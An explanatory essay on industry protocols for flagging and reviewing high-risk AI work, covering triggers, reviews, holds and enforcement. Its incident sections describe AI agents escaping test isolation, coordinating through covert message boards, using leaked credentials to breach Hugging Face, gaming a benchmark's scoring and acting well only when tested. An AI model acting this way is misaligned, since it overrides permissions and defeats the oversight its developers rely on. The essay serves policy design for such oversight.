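# Industry-wide protocols for flagging and reviewing high-risk AI work: design and enforcement

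## What a flag-and-review protocol is

Under a flag-and-review protocol, AI developers report work on potentially dangerous systems to a reviewer while the work is still under way, then wait for the answer or act on it. Such protocols mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They address large dangers, such as a model that helps someone produce a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or one that works around its developer's restrictions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage such risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This is still the case in December. The main agreements are promises, and an industry-wide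 protocol exists only in proposals.

### The five parts

1. A trigger is the condition that makes a report obligatory. It can be an amount of computation, a capability that a test has measured, an activity that the developer plans, or an incident.
2. A flag is the formal notice that a piece of work has met a trigger.
3. A review is an examination of the flagged work by people who are not running it.
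4. A decision is the recorded outcome of the review: go ahead, go ahead under conditions, or stop.
5. A consequence is what the decision changes in practice, including what happens to a developer that ignores it.

The protocol may also impose a hold, which stops training, internal use or release until the review ends or the developer meets the review's conditions. If the trigger isn't fixed in advance, developers can choose when to report, and they can ignore the review if it has no consequence.

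Larkfield, an invented company, plans to train a model under the project name Heron. It has joined a protocol whose members must flag any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses the same figure to define the models it covers. Heron will need about three times that amount, so the plan alone meets the trigger, months before there is a model to test.

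Larkfield files its flag in January. The filing covers the planned computation, the training data, how smaller models of the same design behaved, and which dangerous capabilities Larkfield predicts Heron may have. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) proposed much the same contents for a notice to governments before training. Reviewers from outside the Heron team question the predictions and record a decision in February. Larkfield may train the model if it tests for hacking ability at set points during the run and limits who can access the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. The hold on training ends, and Larkfield must meet both conditions from then on.

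In May a half-trained Heron exploits software flaws that Larkfield, in its January filing, had predicted it would miss. The test result is a new trigger, so Larkfield files again. This time the hold applies to internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of the model, while training continues. The reviewers let a small group try Heron on computers with no link to the company network. In July they approve wider use, on condition that Larkfield monitors every session. A month later Larkfield finds through this monitoring that Heron used an employee's password to finish a task after the system had refused it access. Larkfield flags the incident, and the reviewers tell it to keep Heron off its most sensitive systems until it has retrained the model. In October Larkfield raises the last flag, for its plan to release Heron. The reviewers allow a limited release to firms that defend computer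 networks, with general release to follow if eight weeks pass without a serious incident.

Anthropic carried out something close to one round of flagging and review in February 2026. Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, worried the company, so it kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours. Anthropic described the review in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), interpretability (what goes on inside the model) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from employees, checked whether the model was concealing its abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. Research leaders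 reviewed the resulting recommendation, and the company opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February.

Anthropic's hold only partly resembles Larkfield's protocol. Anthropic fixed no threshold beforehand and acted on a judgement it made during training, and its own research leaders decided when the hold would end.

### Why a review before release can come too late

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. This internal period varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, whereas outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5, though OpenAI may have tested that model for longer itself. A review that begins when a company prepares a release misses whatever happened during earlier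 internal use.

A company may also never release its strongest model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20 per cent expected a public release. The sample is small and these are expectations, but companies have a clear motive, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its rivals cannot use it. One participant thought that companies would keep the strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it. In that case, a rule that applied only to releases would cover the cheaper models but not the strongest one.

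Delaney and colleagues divide the danger inside the company into misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's code, so a model that acts against instructions can do more damage there than in a customer's chat window. Employees may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public version. If a copy of the weights leaves the company, it cannot be recovered, and whoever holds it can remove the remaining safeguards. Delaney and colleagues are less worried about theft by outside hackers, since they doubt that an unreleased model is any easier to steal than a released one.

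People whom no reviewer had approved have already used models that Anthropic was deliberately keeping from the public. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly built simple websites with Mythos Preview, and nobody is known to have taken any weights.

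A release review cannot prevent accidents during testing, because a company needs test results before it can ask anyone to approve a release. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have run in isolation. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

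The earlier a review takes place, the less the reviewers know. Before training, they have only predictions to examine. Even the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which examined a working model, missed its worst behaviour, which emerged later in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model, and conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions internally. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long working sessions on networked computers, and the short deadline had led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from the model at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

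Internal use is a good test only if someone is watching and has the power to stop it. With that condition, this case could support internal use as the best available test, and the UK government advised developers to deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. The early review caught some problems and the monitoring caught others, so a protocol needs both. It also needs a trigger for another review after incidents like the one that sent Heron back to its reviewers in August.

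### Pauses, licences and safety frameworks

A pause on development stops a whole class of work, whatever the merits of a particular project. A slowdown also applies to a whole field but is milder. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly called for a slowdown. A hold applies to one project for a stated reason, so Larkfield's competitors carry on working while Heron waits. But a hold differs from a pause only if it can end. If reviewers may leave a flag unanswered for as long as they like, Larkfield effectively faces a pause.

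A licensing system, usually run by a state, bars a company from developing AI until it has permission. A flag-and-review protocol lets the company do anything that meets no trigger, so a firm that trains only small, harmless models never has to deal with a reviewer. The difference is smaller for projects that meet a trigger, and it nearly disappears if reviewers can refuse them. A protocol with low triggers and powerful reviewers would be a licensing system for most of the industry, so people who object to licensing have reason to check where a protocol's triggers are set, whatever it is called.

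Safety frameworks are the easiest to mistake for a flag-and-review protocol because they contain some of its parts. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework can set triggers and consequences, but the developer usually judges its own compliance and can change the text, as Anthropic did when it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Developers also make some important decisions outside their frameworks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and stated that its policy did not require this. A flag-and-review protocol can use a framework as its rulebook, but it adds a duty to notify someone and a response written by someone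 outside the project team.

### Origins

The idea comes from the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) listed the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, for "all major public releases". They also promised to protect unreleased weights and to create or join a forum for sharing safety standards and information about dangerous capabilities. They did not promise to notify a reviewer before training or to wait for anyone's approval. The commitments were to last until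 regulation covered substantially the same issues. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". In October a UK government paper went further with a list of optional practices. It suggested that developers tell governments about a model before training, during training and at deployment, justify the training run in advance, report when a model reached a risk threshold, and prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards were missing.

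At the UK's AI Safety Summit the following month, companies and governments agreed that authorities could examine models before public release. The agreement had no legal force, according to Computer Sweden's *Myndigheter får granska AI-modeller innan de släpps*, which relayed the Financial Times. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies undertook in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would follow the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for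 American brokers. On 9 November, seven companies signed a call in Paris for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The most recent agreement is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with industry backing on 4 December.

### Four degrees of bindingness

How binding these agreements are depends on whether they are promises, industry norms, contracts or laws. If Larkfield has only promised to file a flag and starts training Heron without doing so, it loses some reputation, but only if somebody finds out. The 2023 commitments and the autumn 2026 agreements are all promises. For instance, the French presidency's announcement of the Paris call gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

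A promise can become an industry norm, or de facto standard, which firms follow because customers, partners or rivals expect it. Within weeks of the White House announcement, two lawyers, De Waal and Davis, advised in *Seven Leading AI Development Firms Agree to Conduct Principles* that the commitments might count as some of the first "best practices" in AI and could gain weight while there was no legislation. They said firms that hadn't signed should consider the commitments too. Under such a norm, Larkfield could lose business because of its omission. But a norm depends on what firms actually do, so the expectation to file would disappear if several large developers stopped filing.

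Contracts are more definite. Larkfield might owe the flag to a customer, an insurer or an industry body it has joined, and that party could use the contract's remedies, such as damages, termination or expulsion. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could bind its members this way if membership comes with enforceable rules. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out.

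Law binds even developers that would never have signed a voluntary protocol. Delaney and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. In the European Union, voluntary and legal commitments overlap. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it, but those that decline must still show that they comply with the AI Act. A law can also make only part of a protocol binding. The two state laws require a developer to describe its safety practices and follow that description, but they set no minimum standard for what the plan contains. Larkfield could therefore be legally required to report on Heron but not to let an outsider review it.

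## Choosing what must be flagged

Reviewers see only the work that meets a trigger, so the choice of triggers determines what the protocol covers. Governments have mostly started with triggers based on the amount of computation used in training, because a company knows that figure before training begins.

### Training compute

A compute trigger counts the arithmetic operations that go into training. For most language models the total comes to about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

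training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose that Larkfield's Heron will have one trillion parameters and train on 50 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold of 10²⁶. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may argue otherwise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

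Belfield conceded that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers often discover these only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen the model. A compute trigger also spares small firms, since only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and each carries out one or two a year.

Outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing the model. Training Heron would take about 87 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed. A job of that size is hard to hide from the data centre's operator. Belfield suggested that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one version, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether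 the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Larkfield could try to avoid the trigger by splitting Heron's training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced, so that no single run reaches 10²⁶. California's law prevents this by adding the computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success) to the original total. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is harder to deal with. If Heron learns from a stronger model that a competitor built, the computation used to train that model doesn't appear in Larkfield's total. Larkfield could also leave out the operations Heron uses for practice attempts during reinforcement learning, unless the rule says they count.

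Even an honestly reported total is becoming a weaker guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by further training V3's base model, mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. At the time, o1 was one of the strongest reasoning models.

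Post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, can also change how a model behaves without making it much larger. When OpenAI's agents (models working through tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During one of the training runs, it increasingly probed systems outside its task and sometimes earned a reward for doing so. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, so a compute trigger would have put both models in much the same class.

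Computation after training matters too. OpenAI found that the amount of reasoning it allowed its agents affected how often they joined the unauthorised message board behind the attack, and that misbehaviour could become more likely as they reasoned for longer. In a later test, it found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The total computation used for training stayed the same in both cases.

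Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. A fixed threshold could also become too broad. He thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2,000 times California's figure, would be possible by 2030, and by then a threshold of 10²⁶ could cover many unremarkable models. Compute still gives early notice that a large project is coming, but it is a poor guide to what the project will be able to do, and an efficient small model may never reach the threshold.

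### Measured capability

A capability trigger fires when tests indicate that a model can do something dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has two capability levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In hacking, High includes a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Anthropic's equivalents for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far greater damage.

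These definitions track the danger much more closely than a count of operations does, but somebody has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to "significant" help. They also cover only the listed capabilities, so a decision like Anthropic's to withhold Mythos Preview can fall outside them.

The trigger cannot fire until there is a model to test, so the timing of tests matters. Avin, in *AI Regulation*, drew a flowchart in which a developer first trains a minimal version of its model and submits it to outside evaluators. The developer then enlarges the model step by step, has evaluators examine each intermediate version, and stops if any version shows unexpected risky behaviour. More checks follow when the developer trains the model for particular tasks and before release. Avin acknowledged that the scheme did not cover a model that becomes deceptive between two steps without warning.

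Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests if they have access to the model, but the tests may be faulty. ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running when its agents broke out, asks a model to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. If all 198 are, no model can score above 78 per cent without cheating, so a trigger set at 80 per cent could never fire on an honestly earned score.

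Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the same runs with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its strings. They could have submitted correct answers without exploiting anything, though they wrongly believed the scoring system would catch them.

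A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test its model with little time to reason, without tools, or with its safety filters on. It can also delay testing until just before release. The trigger therefore has to specify the test conditions and how often the developer must repeat the test.

### Planned activity

Activity triggers depend on what a developer is about to do, regardless of its model's size or test scores. They apply when a team plans the work, so a reviewer can ask for changes before anything runs.

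Reinforcement learning with internet access is a good candidate for mandatory flagging. In May 2026 OpenAI ran a training experiment in which agents could reach the internet through a controlled service. When one agent could not find a file it needed, it tried to get it with a Hugging Face user's access token, a kind of password that someone had left exposed online. Later that month, agents in another research project found six exposed tokens and used them to build a relay on Hugging Face's service that could send requests to other sites. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this second incident to the July breach, but the incident still suggests that giving a model internet access during training deserves its own review.

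For internal deployment, the trigger can depend on how many employees will use the model and which company systems it can access. Automated AI research is harder to define, because a company can move gradually, perhaps without ever making an explicit decision, from using a model as an assistant to letting it run experiments alone. The trigger could be the first time the developer lets a model start training runs or change training code without a person's approval each time. Such permissions leave a record that a reviewer can inspect.

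The main weakness of activity triggers is that outsiders are unlikely to see plans. Unless a reviewer has access to permission settings, logs and staff, Larkfield could relabel Heron's automated research as "code maintenance", or describe wide internal use as a test. A trigger based on what the model can reach is harder to evade than one based on the project's purpose.

People can also give a wrong answer in good faith. OpenAI thought its ExploitGym agents were isolated from the internet, but the agents could use Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages and could itself reach the internet. If staff had been asked on a form whether the model had internet access, they would probably have honestly answered "no". A better question is which systems the model can reach and what those systems can reach in turn.

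### Incidents

An incident trigger flags work after something has gone wrong, such as a model leaving its test environment or using a password without permission. It works even if nobody predicted the behaviour. The damage may already be done by then, so the trigger should include failed attempts. On 8 May 2026 an OpenAI agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet, and failed. A rule that required actual harm would not have covered this attempt, which came two months before the breach.

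OpenAI has since been developing triggers of this kind for its own staff, with a required response for each level of severity. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another organisation's security controls.

The company's own monitoring usually provides the first evidence, though a victim outside the company may notice too. A developer can avoid the trigger, deliberately or not, by monitoring less or by treating an event as an ordinary technical fault. OpenAI conceded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. For example, a team may repair a broken server without checking what the model was doing to it.

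### How wide to set a trigger

A broad trigger misses fewer dangerous projects but sends more harmless ones to review. Suppose that Larkfield and its competitors start 200 projects a year, of which 10 need some restraint, and that each review takes one person three weeks. These numbers are invented.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Projects needing restraint that it catches | 9 | 6 |
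| Projects needing restraint that it misses | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless projects that it flags | 60 | 10 |
| Total reviews | 69 | 16 |
| Share of reviews that are warranted | 13% | 37.5% |
| Reviewer-weeks | 207 | 48 |

More than a third of the narrow trigger's reviews are warranted, a higher share than for the broad trigger, but it misses four dangerous projects. The broad trigger catches three of those four and takes 159 more reviewer-weeks. Each extra catch therefore takes 53 weeks, or about a year of one reviewer's work. That much work is easy to justify if the missed project could have led to the theft of a dangerous model, but hard to justify if the worst outcome was a minor fault that monitoring would have caught anyway.

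The broad trigger takes more of reviewers' time and also delays 50 additional harmless projects. If each waits two weeks, companies lose 100 project-weeks. They will lobby for a narrower trigger, or be tempted to describe their projects in ways that avoid review.

The advantage of the broad trigger also disappears if nobody pays for the extra reviewers. If reviewers had only the 48 weeks of staff time that the narrow trigger needs, each of the 69 flags would get about three and a half working days. If the rush led them to approve a third of the dangerous projects, they would stop six, no more than under the narrow trigger.

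A short first review would save time. Suppose a reviewer spends half a week on each of the 69 flags, clears 45 harmless projects and sends the other 24 to full review. The first stage takes 34.5 weeks and the second 72, for a total of 106.5 weeks, about half the time needed to review all 69 in full. All nine dangerous projects still get a full review, as long as the first reviewer doesn't clear one by mistake.

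A protocol can also combine triggers to flag more or fewer projects. If a project must both use a large model and have internet access to be flagged, fewer harmless projects will be reviewed, but a small model with internet access won't be reviewed either. If either condition is enough, the small model will be reviewed, along with many ordinary projects.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 12 May an agent in an earlier training run left a note in Artifactory to request a missing file, and the next day other agents began to find such notes. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI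 team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the evaluation, where agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into the network, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy use by the agents caused the server to fail. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise the following day, took the server offline and blocked the flaws they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

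Within a day agents were back on the internet, and they soon built a new message board by putting messages in folder names. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on 10 July. On 11 July an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's live servers. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 server workers, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

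The two investigations differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks so that they could cheat. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. Either way, nobody at OpenAI had intended an attack, so a trigger that depended on the developer's purpose would have missed it. The four kinds of trigger would have given very different amounts of warning before that first command on 11 July.

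| Trigger | When it could have fired | Warning before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training, if the model passed the threshold | Unknown, since OpenAI gave no FLOP total |
| Measured capability | 26 June, if a real exploit counts as a test result | 15 days |
| Planned activity | Before the ExploitGym run that was under way on 26 June | At least 15 days |
| Incident | 26 May, 27 June and 5 July | 46, 14 and 6 days |

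The compute trigger would have been of little use. Reviewers might have learned from it that OpenAI was training a large model, but nothing about the package server. A formal capability trigger would have come too late, because OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out what the model could do. A capability trigger helps only if reviewers also accept evidence from outside the test, such as the previously unknown flaw that agents exploited on 26 June.

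An activity trigger for hacking tests with safeguards off would have sent the plan to a reviewer in time. The reviewer might still have missed the problem, since OpenAI's own staff believed that the environment was secure and an outsider might have accepted their description.

The case for an incident trigger is the strongest, since OpenAI had three clear chances to use one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Staff did act on 5 July, but they repaired the server and restarted the evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another. Holding the evaluations until someone outside the team had explained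 how the agents gained control might have prevented the runs that led to the breach.

The evidence from this case is limited. OpenAI is the only source for the events of May. It also set the period METR investigated, which began on 26 June, and METR's investigation dealt mostly with the week from 7 July. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Neither report gives the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether an incident trigger, which would have caught this breach, would also have halted dozens of ordinary experiments.

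### The American policy on dangerous biology

Biologists have had to decide which experiments to flag for much longer than AI developers have. The United States used to rely mainly on lists of dangerous agents and types of experiment. That changed on 20 July 2026, when the White House approved a replacement for its 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the change as a move from lists to a broader test of risk.

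The United States Government's (2026) policy on "dangerous gain-of-function" research can apply to any biological agent. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct one. Research meets the definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. This single definition covers plans, results and forecasts, whereas an AI protocol would need separate activity, incident and capability triggers to do the same.

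Before applying for federal money, a researcher must confirm in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund. Work that might produce one of the outcomes goes to an independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. If a project already under way may meet the definition, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose existing funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

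A list is easy to apply, but it misses whatever its writers left out. The broader definition can flag work that needs no review. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight but thought the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. It also notes that 40 projects suspended in 2025, under the presidential order that led to the policy, remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If most of them are harmless, they are a real example of the broad trigger's 60 unnecessary reviews.

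It is too early to judge the new definition by its results. Under the policy's opening section, federal agencies have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, although Mondaq reports 120 days. The suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place. The policy works mainly through federal funding, so it only encourages institutions without such funding to follow equivalent procedures.

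The policy's audit rule would be useful to an AI protocol whatever its triggers. The independent body may audit up to 25 per cent of the projects whose researchers declared that the definition did not apply. In the invented example, the narrow trigger leaves 184 projects unflagged, four of which need restraint. A random audit of a quarter would cover 46 projects and, on average, include one of the four. The other three would remain undiscovered, but the industry would learn that its trigger was too narrow.

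## Filing a flag inside a company

A trigger has no effect until somebody reports that a project has met it, so Larkfield needs rules on who reports, how quickly the report must reach a reviewer, and what happens to Heron in the meantime.

### From first notice to reviewer

Larkfield's procedure, like the company, is invented:

1. The project lead must raise a flag before starting any planned work that meets a trigger. The safety team and all other employees may raise one at any time, and monitoring software raises one automatically when it detects a possible breach.
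2. A safety officer from outside the project logs the flag and passes it to the reviewers within 24 hours. The officer may comment on a flag but may not reject it.
3. Planned work does not start. If a running model may be breaching a security boundary, staff pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other work continues under its existing limits until the reviewers decide whether to impose a hold.
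4. The project lead completes the full filing within five working days. If the lead misses the deadline, all the work that the flag covers stops.
5. Any hold lasts until the reviewers record a decision and the project meets their conditions.

Larkfield copied the 30-minute limit from OpenAI, which expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a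 false positive. The system increases the monitored models' computation by an estimated 20 per cent.

This rule might not have stopped OpenAI's evaluations in June. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but the on-call staff knew where it came from and thought it was harmless. Larkfield should therefore call an alarm false only if the behaviour didn't happen. If it did happen, the pause should continue even if staff can explain it.

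The officer in step 2 cannot reject flags, because a filter inside the company could stop a warning from reaching anyone else. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework that lets any employee flag misalignment (behaviour an AI's developers did not intend) and ask the company to publish it, ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported. But senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Such a filter saves time, since some reports will be trivial, but it also lets a few managers end the matter when their employer has an interest in the answer. Larkfield instead sends every flag to the short first review described earlier, which takes longer but leaves a record outside the project.

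### What goes into a filing

A filing should let someone who has never worked on Heron judge whether the work is safe. It sets out the purpose of the work, the model's expected capabilities, its access to tools and networks, the safeguards, the test results and the remaining risk, and it names one person who is responsible. Delaney and colleagues would add the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusion, a clear statement of uncertainty, and a reason for any missing evidence. They also want a technical annex with the prompts, software and scoring rules, so that others can repeat the tests.

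Larkfield filed its second flag in May, when a half-trained Heron did better than expected at hacking. A short version might look like this:

| Item | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | On 11 May Heron exploited 9 of 40 software flaws in a test. The January filing predicted that it would exploit none at this stage. |
| Purpose | To let 300 engineers use Heron for writing and testing code while training continues. |
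| Expected capabilities | 15 to 25 of the 40 flaws by the end of training. Confidence is low, because the last prediction was wrong. |
| Tools and networks | Heron can run code and read the company's code repository. The repository connects to a package server, which can reach the internet. |
| Safeguards | Larkfield logs every session. Its monitor caught 46 of 50 planted violations and raised 3 false alarms per 1,000 harmless sessions. |
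| Test conditions | Four hours per flaw, with tools and without safety filters. Full methods are in the annex. |
| Remaining risk | Heron might get onto the internet through the package server before anyone responds to an alert. |
| Best argument against approval | The planted violations came from a weaker model, so the monitor may miss more of Heron's. |
| Responsible person | Dana Whitlock, Heron project lead. |

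The network entry lists the route through the package server. Reviewers therefore had reason to restrict Heron to computers with no link to the company network, as they did in May. An entry that read "no direct internet access" would have left that route out.

The monitor's two figures are useful only together. If each of the 300 engineers starts ten sessions a day, the monitor will raise about nine false alarms a day, few enough for staff to investigate. Larkfield could make the monitor more sensitive to catch the other four planted violations, but if false alarms rose to 300 a day, staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

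### Regular reports on internal use

Many small changes can together make a model more dangerous even if none of them meets a trigger. Two papers from 2026 therefore recommend regular reports on internal use. Delaney and colleagues organise their report around the two dangers they see inside a company, misbehaving models and malicious insiders. For each danger, the developer gives evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

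| | Misbehaving model | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at hacking and AI research, and ability to hide its reasoning | Extra help that the internal model gives with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved, and past misbehaviour | Background checks and records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, and how often the monitor catches planted misbehaviour | Number of people at each level of access, and logging of their sessions |

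The three kinds of evidence do not stay equally reliable over time. A claim that a model lacks the means to do harm weakens as models become more capable. Evidence about opportunity is strongest when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because very capable models that are widely used inside a company may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since some models behave well only when being tested.

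Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, sort the information by subject: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They ask, for example, how long models work without human direction and which uses the company prohibits. Since a full report would be a burden, they would start with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
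- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

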